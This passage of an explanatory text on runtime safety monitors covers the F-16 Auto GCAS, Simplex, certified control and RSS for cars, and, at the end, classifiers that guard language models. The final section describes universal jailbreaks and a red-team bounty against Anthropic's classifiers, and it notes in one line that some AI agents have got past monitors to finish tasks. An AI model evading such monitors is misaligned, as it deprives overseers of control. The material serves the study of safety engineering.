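TCAS and ACAS X only advise pilots, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. Fighter pilots can pass out in tight turns, which drain blood from the brain. Auto GCAS, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16, takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground.

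*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity (9 g). His aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, told him three times over the radio to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

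The pilot is the controller here, and Auto GCAS is the monitor.

### How the system times its recovery

Auto GCAS repeats a short cycle throughout the flight:

1. It estimates the aircraft's position, speed and orientation, using a navigation unit that combines GPS with motion sensors.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights, plus a safety buffer.
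4. If the path clears the buffer, it does nothing. Otherwise it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

It hands control back as soon as the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain.

In the second step, Auto GCAS predicts the path of its own recovery maneuver, whereas TCAS projects the aircraft's present course. The Auto GCAS prediction therefore doesn't depend on what the pilot does next.

A simplified calculation shows how much height a recovery takes. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 200 m/s (about 390 knots) and needs one second to roll upright. In level flight, 1 g of lift supports the aircraft's weight, so a 5 g pull leaves about 4 g to bend its path upwards. That path is part of a circle with radius

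v²/(4g) = 200²/39.2 ≈ 1,020 metres,

and the pull-up costs 1,020 × (1 − cos θ) metres of height, where θ is the dive angle.

| Dive angle | Height lost while rolling | Height lost in the pull-up | Lowest height at which recovery still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 100 m | 140 m | 240 m |
| 60° | 170 m | 510 m | 680 m |

A monitor with one fixed height limit would have to set it at 680 metres to cover the steeper dive. It would then take control more than four seconds too early in the shallower dive, and it would make low-level flying impossible. A formula based on speed and dive angle would solve this over flat ground, but the system also needs the map to detect a mountain ahead.

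### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

Hobbs and colleagues give the system's main requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", an automatic pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably make pilots switch the system off.

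To avoid doing harm, Auto GCAS doesn't act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or when equipment it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. To avoid interfering, the system stays inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off or choose a smaller terrain buffer for low flying. Each exception means the system won't prevent some collisions. TCAS has a similar gap because it blocks its strongest advice near the ground.

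The designers also needed to know how late a recovery should begin. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, measured back from the moment when a recovery, if started then, would only just scrape the ground. A fly-up inside that limit doesn't count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

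In the 30° dive above, the aircraft loses 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so Auto GCAS should act between 390 and 240 metres. In the 60° dive, it should act between about 940 and 680 metres.

Because it acts late, Auto GCAS also avoids the difficult task of determining whether a dive is intentional. A pilot diving at a practice target and an unconscious pilot may follow the same path for most of the dive. A monitor that acted ten seconds earlier would have to tell them apart, but in the last 1.5 seconds both need the same manoeuvre. Auto GCAS can wait this long because it flies the recovery itself, while TCAS has to allow five seconds for the crew to react.

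The drawback is a small margin for error. If the map shows a ridge 100 metres too low, or the aircraft pulls up less sharply than predicted, the buffer has to cover the difference.

### Flight tests and aircraft saved

Work on the system began decades before it entered service. Asia Times reports that early versions from the 1990s had problems with their data and that developers re-engineered the system between 2003 and 2010. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, reports that final testing produced 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 flights without a failure. By a standard statistical calculation, this gives 95% confidence that fewer than about one fly-up in 560 would fail under similar conditions.

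The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The manufacturer's count is at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to the head of Lockheed Martin Israel, quoted in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Both counts include one more pilot than aircraft because one of the F-16s had two seats.

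Some pilots counted as saved might have recovered without the system. In December 2025 the pilot of a Taiwanese F-16 without Auto GCAS passed out at 20,000 feet, woke at about 6,000 after repeated calls from another pilot, and flew home. But if Auto GCAS acts only in the last second or two, a pilot has almost no time left to wake up and pull out, so the count of saves is more believable.

Measuring the system's coverage requires both the number of saves and the number of crashes it should have prevented but didn't. AFRL states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from controlled flight into terrain, which it says account for 75% of all F-16 deaths. By those figures, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The 98% figure is an estimate of what the system can do, and the number of saves alone can't confirm it.

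The F-35 received the system in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Crashes it did not prevent

On 6 May 2023 an F-16 equipped with Auto GCAS crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as it was entering cloud. The navigation unit's data became invalid. The pilot's main horizon display kept moving but was wrong, with no sign of a fault. His standby display differed from it, and he could no longer tell which way was up. He ejected 710 feet above the ground and had minor injuries.

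Auto GCAS is designed for emergencies such as a disoriented pilot descending through cloud. But it needed the same navigation data, and it had reported its own failure at the time of the power loss.

Shutting down was probably the right response. A system with a false horizon could roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground, a danger that Hobbs and colleagues mention. The rule that the system must not act on failed equipment prevented that, but it also left the pilot without protection.

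The accident also shows that a monitor's independence depends on the hazard. When a pilot passes out, the navigation unit keeps working, so the monitor is unaffected. At Osan, one electrical fault both confused the pilot and disabled the monitor. An average coverage figure would obscure this difference, as it did for the simulated car whose monitor worked well on some hazards and badly on others. A separate navigation source for Auto GCAS might have helped if it also had its own power supply.

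In December 2023 another F-16 crashed off South Korea in bad weather. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports that the aircraft's navigation unit and the backup had both failed. Auto GCAS relies on that type of navigation unit, but the failures alone don't establish why Auto GCAS didn't save the aircraft.

Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea on 6 January 2026. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that Taiwan's aircraft did not yet have Auto GCAS because the system needs digital flight controls and theirs are older analogue ones. A former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, since the system can't work if the mission computer fails.

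### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller's commands during operation and changes any that would be unsafe. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which has a primary controller for normal operation, a simpler backup controller, and a switch between them. On the F-16, the pilot is the primary controller and the roll and pull-up maneuver is the backup.

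The switch has to operate before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. It hasn't crashed, but no braking can save it. The switch must therefore keep the machine inside a smaller region, the set of states from which the backup can always recover. For a vehicle approaching a wall, this recovery region is

v² ≤ 2ad,

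where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and d the distance to the wall.

Before passing on a command, the monitor calculates where the command would take the machine in the next instant. If the machine would still be inside the recovery region, the monitor passes the command on; otherwise, the backup takes over.

The robot from the introduction moves at 1 m/s and its brakes slow it at 1 m/s², so it needs 0.5 metres to stop. Its monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, and for simplicity we assume the brakes respond at once. At 0.8 metres from the wall, the controller commands the same speed. That would bring the robot to 0.6 metres, which leaves enough room to stop, so the monitor allows it. At the next check, continuing would bring the robot to 0.4 metres, which is too close, so the monitor brakes at 0.6 metres and the robot stops 0.1 metres from the wall.

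The robot never hits the wall, whatever the controller commands, because the monitor allows a step only if braking will still work afterwards. Engineers can therefore replace the controller with a neural network, or retrain it every week, without repeating the proof. The coverage figure for Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car might not hold after such a change, because it depended on which mistakes the controller made.

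The proof assumes that the machine starts inside the region, that the sensors are right, and that the backup performs as calculated. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2024), in *The Safety Filter*, stress that such guarantees hold only under stated operating conditions. Auto GCAS falls short of the ideal because a pilot can fly too slowly for the recovery to work. The system warns the pilot about the low speed but does not prevent it.

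Engineers can map the recovery region in advance, as the formula does for the robot, or the monitor can test each state by simulating the backup from there. Auto GCAS uses simulation, because the region for a fast aircraft over mountains would be very hard to write down. The simulation must end in a state where the machine can stay safe. An aeroplane can't stop as a car can, so its simulation might end with it flying in a circle clear of obstacles. Small errors in the model grow as the monitor simulates further ahead.

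### Why engineers can check this prediction

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a model of the surroundings, so it is more than a threshold monitor. Engineers can still assess its predictions much more easily than those of the risk-based supervisors for cars, for three reasons.

The system predicts the movement of one known aircraft. Engineers have measured how an F-16 responds to its controls, and they can allow for its speed and load. The terrain doesn't move or react to the aircraft, and surveyors can check the map before anyone flies. Because the recovery is always the same, test pilots can fly it repeatedly and compare the actual path with the predicted one.

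The system also doesn't need to estimate any probabilities, such as how likely the pilot is to wake up or a ridge is to be there. The supervisor in the merging example, by contrast, depended on a very small probability that would be hard to measure.

The single manoeuvre also benefits pilots. They already learn to roll level and pull up when in trouble near the ground, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots think well of the system.

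### Moving obstacles and a choice of recoveries

Unlike terrain, another aircraft can change course. If it can accelerate sideways at 5 g, it may be 25 metres from its predicted position after one second, 220 metres after three and about 610 after five. To guarantee that there is no collision, a monitor must keep clear of everywhere the other aircraft could be, so it has to act earlier and will interrupt more flights that would have been safe.

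On the ground, the same caution can keep a machine from doing its job. Hsu and colleagues recall early robots that froze among pedestrians, and prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway exit because they could not find a gap that their software classed as safe. Assigning probabilities to other people's movements would let the machine proceed, but the safety guarantee would then depend on those probabilities.

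A single recovery manoeuvre may not be enough, because pulling up could bring the aircraft into the path of another one above. Auto ACAS, a related system for avoiding other aircraft, considers nine predefined manoeuvres. A common rule is to let the pilot continue while at least one manoeuvre still works, and to start the last one just before it stops working. Adding manoeuvres therefore makes the monitor more permissive, but engineers have to verify each one, and two aircraft with nine options each have 81 possible combinations.

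Handling several hazards at once is harder still. Auto ICAS combines ground and air collision avoidance, so it can reject a maneuver that would avoid another aircraft but hit a hillside. Hobbs and colleagues note that combining them greatly increases cost and development time. The alternative is to keep a separate monitor for each hazard and respond to the most urgent hazard first. Each monitor is then easier to verify, but the aircraft might avoid the ground by flying into a prohibited area.

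Simplex is one way to use a sophisticated planner without trusting it. A neural network can propose a recovery, and a small checker simulates it before accepting it. If the network fails to find a new recovery, the machine follows the last one that passed. This would let a monitor choose among many responses while engineers verify only the checker. Among moving obstacles, however, a recovery that passed a second ago may no longer be safe. The checker has to allow for everything the obstacles could do until the recovery ends, which is the same problem as with the swerving aircraft.

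Recent work on learned controllers also depends on favourable conditions. The proof in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) assumes a filter that always keeps the agent safe. In the simulation by Stolz and colleagues (2026), the monitor had the position of every obstacle, much as Auto GCAS has terrain data, but it still needed correct figures for the vehicle's mass and brakes.

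*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies a boundary that a neural network learned from data. Before retraining, its monitor prevented about 77% of the robot arm's unsafe runs, which is useful but far from the complete protection that Simplex is meant to provide when engineers know the recovery region.

The terrain map may be the hardest part of Auto GCAS to carry over to a car. The system can look up the height of a hill, but no database lists the pedestrians on a street, so a Simplex monitor for a car has to locate them by perception.

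## Certified control: a monitor that checks evidence supplied by the car

A car's monitor has to identify what is on the road, but the best software for this is usually a neural network that nobody can verify. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) leave this work to the controller, which must supply evidence that its next action is safe. A very small monitor then checks the evidence. They chose this design after concluding that a conventional monitor would not be good enough for a car.

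### Three properties that conflict

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be:

- verifiable, which requires it to be small and simple
- tolerant, meaning that it intervenes only when the controller's proposed action would be dangerous
- sensitive, meaning that it keeps the car safe in a wide range of typical conditions, and doesn't merely soften collisions that it could have prevented.

Tolerance means few false alarms, and sensitivity means high coverage. A monitor can easily achieve the first alone by never intervening, or the second alone by never letting the car move. To achieve both, it must distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones, and on a road this seems to require complex perception, which makes the monitor unverifiable. A designer can therefore have any two of tolerance, sensitivity and verifiability, but not all three.

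The paper's example is a monitor that uses LiDAR in snow. Snowflakes reflect the laser, so they show up as objects close to the car. A simple monitor could brake whenever more than a fixed share of readings are closer than the stopping distance. The table uses invented figures.

| Scene | Close readings | Monitor with a 10% limit | Monitor with a 90% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, empty road | 20% | Brakes needlessly | Drives on |
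| Clear weather, motorcycle ahead | 15% | Brakes | Drives on and hits it |

The low limit isn't tolerant and the high limit isn't sensitive. No limit in between works either, because any limit high enough to ignore this snow also ignores the motorcycle. (*Certified Control* has the two failures the wrong way round. It also describes a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the readings, which both limits would miss.)

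A filter that removes snowflakes would help, but engineers would have to show that it never removes part of a real obstacle. The code is small enough that its size doesn't rule out a proof. The controller that Jackson and colleagues built has 2,162 lines, including the snow filter, and they mention that other researchers verified an operating system kernel of about 10,000 lines in 25 to 30 person-years. The harder problem is that nobody can specify exactly which reflections are snow, so a proof could show only that the filter follows its own rule. This problem is much worse for a neural network that looks for pedestrians.

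The argument is a plausible but unproven generalisation about roads. On a closed runway, Sterela's robot could distinguish a lamp from a person with one extra laser. Auto GCAS on the F-16 doesn't need to perceive the ground because it has a terrain map.

### How the certificate works

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can quickly check that 83 × 97 is right. In certified control, the controller finds the answer, using any software its designers like, and the monitor only checks it.

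The controller sends the monitor a certificate containing its proposed action, such as continuing at the current speed, and some sensor readings. The controller can also add an interpretation, such as the position of the lane lines. It chooses which readings to send, but it can't alter them or make them up, because the sensor signs each one with a code that the controller can't forge.

LiDAR readings make good evidence because a laser pulse that reflects off something 60 metres away shows that nothing solid blocked its path before that. If enough of these clear paths lie close together across the lane, no obstacle above a certain size can fit between them.

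In the snow example, the controller looks for readings with few neighbours, treats them as snowflakes and leaves them out. The monitor then makes three checks on the rest:

1. Distance: every reading is at least as far away as the car's stopping distance.
2. Spread: the readings reach both edges of the lane, and the top and bottom of the space the car needs.
3. Density: the gaps between neighbouring readings, and between rows of readings, are within fixed limits.

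The readings come from different distances, so for the last two checks the monitor projects them onto an imaginary vertical plane at the stopping distance.

The monitor doesn't need to recognize snow. When the controller discards readings from scattered snowflakes, the gaps are small and the certificate passes. But if the controller misclassifies a motorcycle as snow and discards those readings, the gap is the size of the motorcycle and the certificate fails the density check.

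### What the proof covers

The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller is nearly 70 times as long. This ratio slightly overstates how much simpler the monitor is, since 2,064 of the controller's lines belong to two general-purpose software libraries and only 98 generate the certificate. But a real car's perception software would be far larger than this controller.

Jackson and colleagues simplified the monitor partly by moving work to the controller. An early version of the monitor sorted the readings itself. They changed the certificate so that the readings arrive already sorted, which made verification "nearly trivial".

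They proved by hand that the code performs the checks correctly. They then had to show that a certificate passes only if the road is clear. This depends on the fact that when the readings along a line are never more than 10 centimetres apart, any object on that line wider than 10 centimetres must touch at least one of them. They proved this by hand too, and an automated prover confirmed it for lines of up to 99 readings.

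From this they conclude that the lane contains no obstacle that is both wider than the largest gap within a row and taller than a height limit. This limit is the largest spacing between rows plus the amount by which a reading may deviate from its row's height. It appears to be slightly too small, because the formula should count the deviation twice. Suppose rows may be 10 centimetres apart and readings may deviate by 2. The formula gives 12 centimetres. But if the readings in the upper row are all 2 centimetres above their row's height and those in the lower row are all 2 centimetres below theirs, the gap is 14 centimetres, and an obstacle 13 centimetres tall would fit through it.

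This error is easy to correct and probably harmless in practice. It arose in the step from a single line of readings to a whole grid, which the automated prover did not check. Although the code is only 32 lines long, an error still got through in how the code relates to the physical road.

### Tests on a model car and on recorded drives

Jackson and colleagues tested the monitor on a one-tenth-scale model race car with a LiDAR and a camera. They dropped confetti in front of the car to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted the certificate when there was enough room ahead. They then used plastic cables to represent fallen branches and modified the controller so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles. The monitor rejected the certificate because of the resulting gaps.

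The confetti test is evidence of tolerance and the cable test is evidence of sensitivity, but the paper again swaps the labels. The paper doesn't report the number of trials, so readers can't calculate coverage or a false alarm rate. The car also ran an earlier version of the monitor than the one the researchers verified, though they consider the two functionally identical.

A second kind of certificate concerns lane lines. The controller sends a camera image and the lines it has found, and the monitor checks that the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. Jackson and colleagues tried this on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system. The monitor caught several wrong detections, each of which openpilot corrected by itself within a few seconds. It also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or a queue of cars hid them. Each check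 took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues consider too slow for a real car. They had not verified the monitor's 325 lines of code.

The monitor could also accept a false lane line. Tesla cars have swerved towards concrete barriers, apparently because sunlight on the barrier looked like a lane line. Jackson and colleagues therefore added LiDAR readings to show that each line lies on the ground. On the model car, this check correctly rejected a strip of tape on a raised platform. But the controller worked out where the ground was, and its certificate contained no evidence that this position was correct.

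### What the monitor still has to trust

A signature shows where a reading came from but not whether it is right. If the DART spacecraft's GPS receiver had signed its velocity reading, the reading would still have been wrong by 0.6 m/s. With certified control, safety no longer depends on the perception software, but it still depends on the sensors, brakes and steering. The controller and monitor also use the same sensor readings, so a sensor fault can cause errors in both. Jackson and colleagues suggest that the monitor could have its own sensor and use the certificate to determine where to look.

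The LiDAR prototype didn't sign its readings. In separate timing tests, signing and checking 100 readings took 1.4 milliseconds with a secret code shared by the sensor and monitor, but about half a second with RSA, a common form of public-key encryption. Only some kinds of signature therefore seem practical.

A reading also has to be recent, or the controller could send one from before an obstacle arrived. In a lane-line demonstration, the sensor signed and timestamped each image, and the monitor rejected images more than 0.8 seconds old. The monitor detected all four malicious controllers in the demonstration, including one that sent old images.

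The LiDAR certificate also contains figures that no sensor has signed, including the position of the lane and the stopping distance. A controller that puts the lane in the wrong place could prove that the wrong strip of road is clear. The certificate also includes the permitted gaps, which a finished monitor would have to set itself because a faulty controller could make them larger.

### Hazards that the certificate leaves out

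The certificate rules out only obstacles above a certain width and height, so a tall, thin pole can go unnoticed. The model car's LiDAR has 16 rows of readings, 2° apart. The self-driving car in the earlier merging example needed 50 metres to stop, and at that distance the rows are about 1.75 metres apart, so many adults would fit between them. The designers would have to accept this gap, limit the car's speed or buy a finer scanner. With rows 0.2° apart, the gap at 50 metres would be about 17 centimetres.

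Size and shape also don't show how dangerous an object is. Jackson and colleagues point out that a paper bag and a falling rock can leave the same hole in a certificate, so the monitor stops the car for both. Ferreira and colleagues made a similar objection to emergency brakes that rely on a laser alone, because such brakes can't respond differently to a pedestrian and a moving car. Certified control has the same problem when its evidence consists only of distances.

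More seriously, the certificate doesn't account for movement. It describes the lane at one moment, so a pedestrian standing beside the lane doesn't affect the result. At the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, a car needs about 25 metres to stop. If the pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, the certificate fails immediately, but the car can't stop in time.

Some facts are also hard to put in a certificate. A LiDAR reading is direct evidence that a line is clear, but a camera image in which the software found no stop sign is poor evidence that there isn't one. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) set out to apply the method to railway signs and described its use for recognising signs and objects as uncertain.

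Jackson and colleagues reply that such limits weaken the safety claim without making it less credible. That is fair, and the claim has an advantage over a coverage figure because it stays true when engineers retrain the controller. But the share of accidents that the monitor prevents can still change, as it did for Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car. This can happen if a new controller causes more accidents of the kinds the certificate omits.

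### When the car cannot produce a certificate

If no valid certificate arrives, the monitor blocks the action or replaces it with a safer one. In the lane-line demonstration, it stopped the car after 0.8 seconds without a certificate. The last accepted image might already have been 0.8 seconds old, so the car could be relying on an image taken 1.6 seconds earlier. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it would travel 48 metres in that time.

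A shorter wait would mean more needless stops. Suppose the controller sends ten certificates a second and one in 1,000 fails even though the road is safe. If every failure stopped the car, it would stop about every 100 seconds. Waiting for eight failures in a row would almost eliminate these stops if the failures were random. But low sun or heavy snow can spoil every certificate for several seconds, and the car would then stop even if the road was safe. Jackson and colleagues suggest that future monitors could collect evidence over several moments and accept a gap that soon closes.

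A conventional monitor stops the car when it detects a danger. A certified-control monitor also stops the car when a bug prevents the controller from proving that the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues think it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that this is more of a problem when stopping is risky. Stopping on a motorway often is risky, and the monitor can't choose a better response because it doesn't model the car's surroundings.

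The controller could prepare for this by proving in advance that it has a safe way to stop. *Planning to Stop* (2026) applies a similar idea to mobile robots. A planner proposes a movement that ends with the robot stopped at its goal, and a separate check certifies the plan, including an emergency braking manoeuvre that lets the robot abandon the movement safely. The guarantee holds only for a limited period, and only if the robot's controller follows the certified plan. On a road, other people may enter the space that the car had reserved for stopping.

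### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A monitor could instead use everything the car's perception system provides and keep only its rules simple. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) does this. It comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, and they developed it at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. Its best-known rule gives the minimum distance to a car ahead that is travelling in the same direction:

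d = [ v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max) ]₊

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a, and it must then brake at a rate of at least b_min. The front car may brake at up to b_max. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

The first two terms give the distance that the rear car covers before it responds, if it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed, and the last is the front car's braking distance. With the merging example's figures (both speeds 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, b_min = 5 m/s², b_max = 10 m/s²) and an acceleration of 2 m/s², the distance is

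10 + 0.25 + 44.1 − 20 ≈ 34 metres,

compared with 30 metres without the acceleration.

When the gap is smaller than this, the rear car must brake at b_min or harder. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a formal proof that this prevents the rear car from hitting the front one, and a similar proof for cars driving towards each other. Other rules cover sideways distances. Under Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, a car must also swerve to avoid a sudden obstacle if it can do so without causing another collision.

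The RSS rules divide responsibility between drivers. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) explains that RSS aims to guarantee a car won't cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. If everybody follows the rules, there are no collisions, but a car that follows them can still be hit by someone who doesn't.

Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* makes the stronger claim that a car using RSS will "never initiate a dangerous situation", and predicts that such cars will cause accidents at a thousandth of the human rate. The proof of the rules can't support this by itself, because it assumes that the car has measured everything correctly. If perception puts the front car's speed at 20 m/s when it is 15, the formula gives 34 metres instead of 43. If perception misses the front car altogether, the car doesn't calculate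 a distance at all.

Jackson and colleagues therefore classify RSS as tolerant and sensitive but probably not verifiable. They suggest including its rules in certificates, for example to cover crossing traffic. This evidence would be harder to check than evidence that a lane is clear. To establish another car's speed, the monitor would need readings from at least two moments and some assurance that they showed the same car, which brings back part of the perception problem.

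### Layers of simpler guards

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) don't expect one monitor to have all three properties. They consider strong assurance infeasible for systems based on machine learning because these systems are opaque and testing them has limits, as Ferreira and colleagues also describe. They would trust such systems as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards.

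A guard is straightforward when it can work without machine learning. For example, a conventional navigation system can check that a drone stays inside its permitted airspace. For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby are "torn" between crude guards that engineers can verify and smoother guards that they can't verify. They also criticise RSS for relying on the same model of the surroundings as the rest of the car.

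The proposed design for cars has three layers. The main driving system uses machine learning. A separate safety system also uses machine learning, but preferably with different sensors or software and a simpler task, such as detecting objects without classifying them and keeping a cautious distance. The layer beneath both is a conventional emergency brake that engineers can verify.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) illustrates this with an object on the road. The main system classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect an unidentified obstacle at close range and stop the car abruptly. The safety system can detect the obstacle earlier and change lanes as a precaution.

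As in the layered design that Schneider and colleagues suggest, the middle layer only has to make emergency braking acceptably rare, which engineers can test. Suppose the main system would trigger the emergency brake once every 100 hours, and the middle layer should prevent 99% of these events. If the middle layer handled about 300 such events without a failure, that would support the 99% figure with 95% confidence. This would take 30,000 hours of driving, or 300 hours for each car in a fleet of 100. Testing directly whether the car is safe enough would take far longer.

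The emergency brake can guarantee safety only against the dangers it covers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents between human-driven cars into 37 categories. A forward-looking brake wouldn't prevent the accidents in many of them. In tests by the American Automobile Association, current systems did nothing to prevent side collisions at intersections. The driving system also has to allow for the brake, and may have to avoid a safe manoeuvre that would trigger it.

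Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore also narrow the conditions in which each guard works. They call these narrower conditions micro-ODDs, after "operational design domain", the usual term for the conditions a system is designed for. One guard might use radar and hard braking in dense traffic, while another might use cameras to look further ahead on a motorway and reduce speed. A selector recognises the conditions and switches to the right guard. Each guard can then be simpler and cause fewer false alarms. But the selector must not fail, because a car that mistakes a city street for a motorway will use the wrong guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think recognising the conditions might be simple enough to verify. That is plausible for types of road but less so for weather, which can change within a few hundred metres.

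Designers can sometimes make the problem easier. A driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track needs much less perception than one that shares the road.

A LiDAR certificate could also serve as a middle layer. If the controller failed to produce one, the car could slow down gently while the radar brake remained available for a real obstacle. A missing certificate would then do less harm than in the original design, where it stops the car.

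### Monitoring the perception itself

Where a laser signal contains too little information, a simple monitor can't use raw camera pixels instead because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, the brightness of individual pixels doesn't show whether a collision is coming. They conclude that engineers should monitor the neural network that finds pedestrians.

Such a monitor can look for camera images unlike those in the network's training data, or for unusual activity inside the network. It can also check the output for consistency. One method in their survey flags objects that appear and disappear between successive video frames. A similar check on classifications might have raised an alarm in Tempe, where Uber's software kept reclassifying the pedestrian for several seconds. Other methods compare the network's output with a second sensor. This works well for shapes and positions, but LiDAR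 can't confirm what a sign means.

The evidence for these monitors is mixed. In an earlier study, Ferreira and colleagues tested several methods and found the results unsatisfactory, although the original papers had reported good ones. Many methods also look for unusual images instead of wrong answers, but a network can handle an unusual image correctly and make a mistake on an ordinary one.

Detecting a problem also doesn't determine what the car should do next. In most studies, the monitor only flags the problem. Ferreira and colleagues describe a few more specific responses, such as removing haze from the image or switching to a backup sensor. They also suggest replacing an uncertain choice between "car" and "truck" with "vehicle". Otherwise the car usually brakes or hands control to a person, who may not react in time.

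Recent proposals are meant to make these monitors easier to assess. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a method that learns human-readable rules for predicting when the perception system is likely to be wrong. An engineer can inspect each rule, but the rules are often less than 100% accurate.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes testing a network statistically under defined conditions to certify a maximum failure rate. In operation, a monitor would start a fallback manoeuvre if the car left those conditions, for instance in extreme weather. The paper's example is a failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence, and it proposes calculating the number of tests from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound. The usual form of that inequality requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ tests. A formula better suited to rare failures reduces this to about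 4.6 billion, if the network passes every one. Certifying a failure rate of one in 10,000 would take only about 46,000 tests, but a network that failed that often would still need a backup safeguard.

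## Monitors for language models and AI agents

A language model produces text, so the hazard may be an answer that explains how to make a weapon. An AI agent is a language model that can also run commands, edit files or open web pages, so the hazard may be a series of actions that nobody authorised. The model is the controller in both cases. No instrument measures these dangers as directly as neutron detectors measure a reactor's power.

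The simplest protection is a fixed limit, such as a list of files that an agent may open or network addresses that it may contact. A small program, which engineers can test thoroughly, compares each request with the list. This is the nearest equivalent to a threshold monitor. But such a program can't assess what an agent sends to a permitted address, and it doesn't stop a model from giving a dangerous answer. A list of forbidden words would block a history student asking about gas attacks in the First World War and miss a chemist who asked for dangerous information without using those words.

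A classifier, usually a neural network trained on examples, assesses a text's meaning to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful. Some classifiers read a single message, and others read a question and its answer together. For agents, developers also use monitors that read a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list, compress a file and upload a file, but by doing all three it could publish the customers' names. A monitor has to assess the situation to detect this.

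Unlike earlier monitors, such as reactor shutdown systems, these also face attempts to get around them. People who want a forbidden answer look for ways past them, and some agents have done the same to finish a task.

### Anthropic's classifiers of 2025

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but people find ways of asking, called jailbreaks, that get past this training. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field, because they could guide someone without expertise through every step of a long process. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried to stop such attacks with two separate classifiers.

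The designers write a "constitution", a list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, and the designers train the classifiers on the results. If a new danger appears, they can change the list and retrain the classifiers.

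One classifier reads the user's request. The other reads the answer as the model produces it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a limit, the system stops the answer. A threshold monitor also compares a number with a limit, but here the number is a neural network's estimate, and nobody can prove that a low estimate means a harmless answer.

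Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, offering rewards of up to $15,000 for getting it to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers at even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. In one report that seemed to succeed, the classifier had flagged the answer, but a programming error let through up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped.

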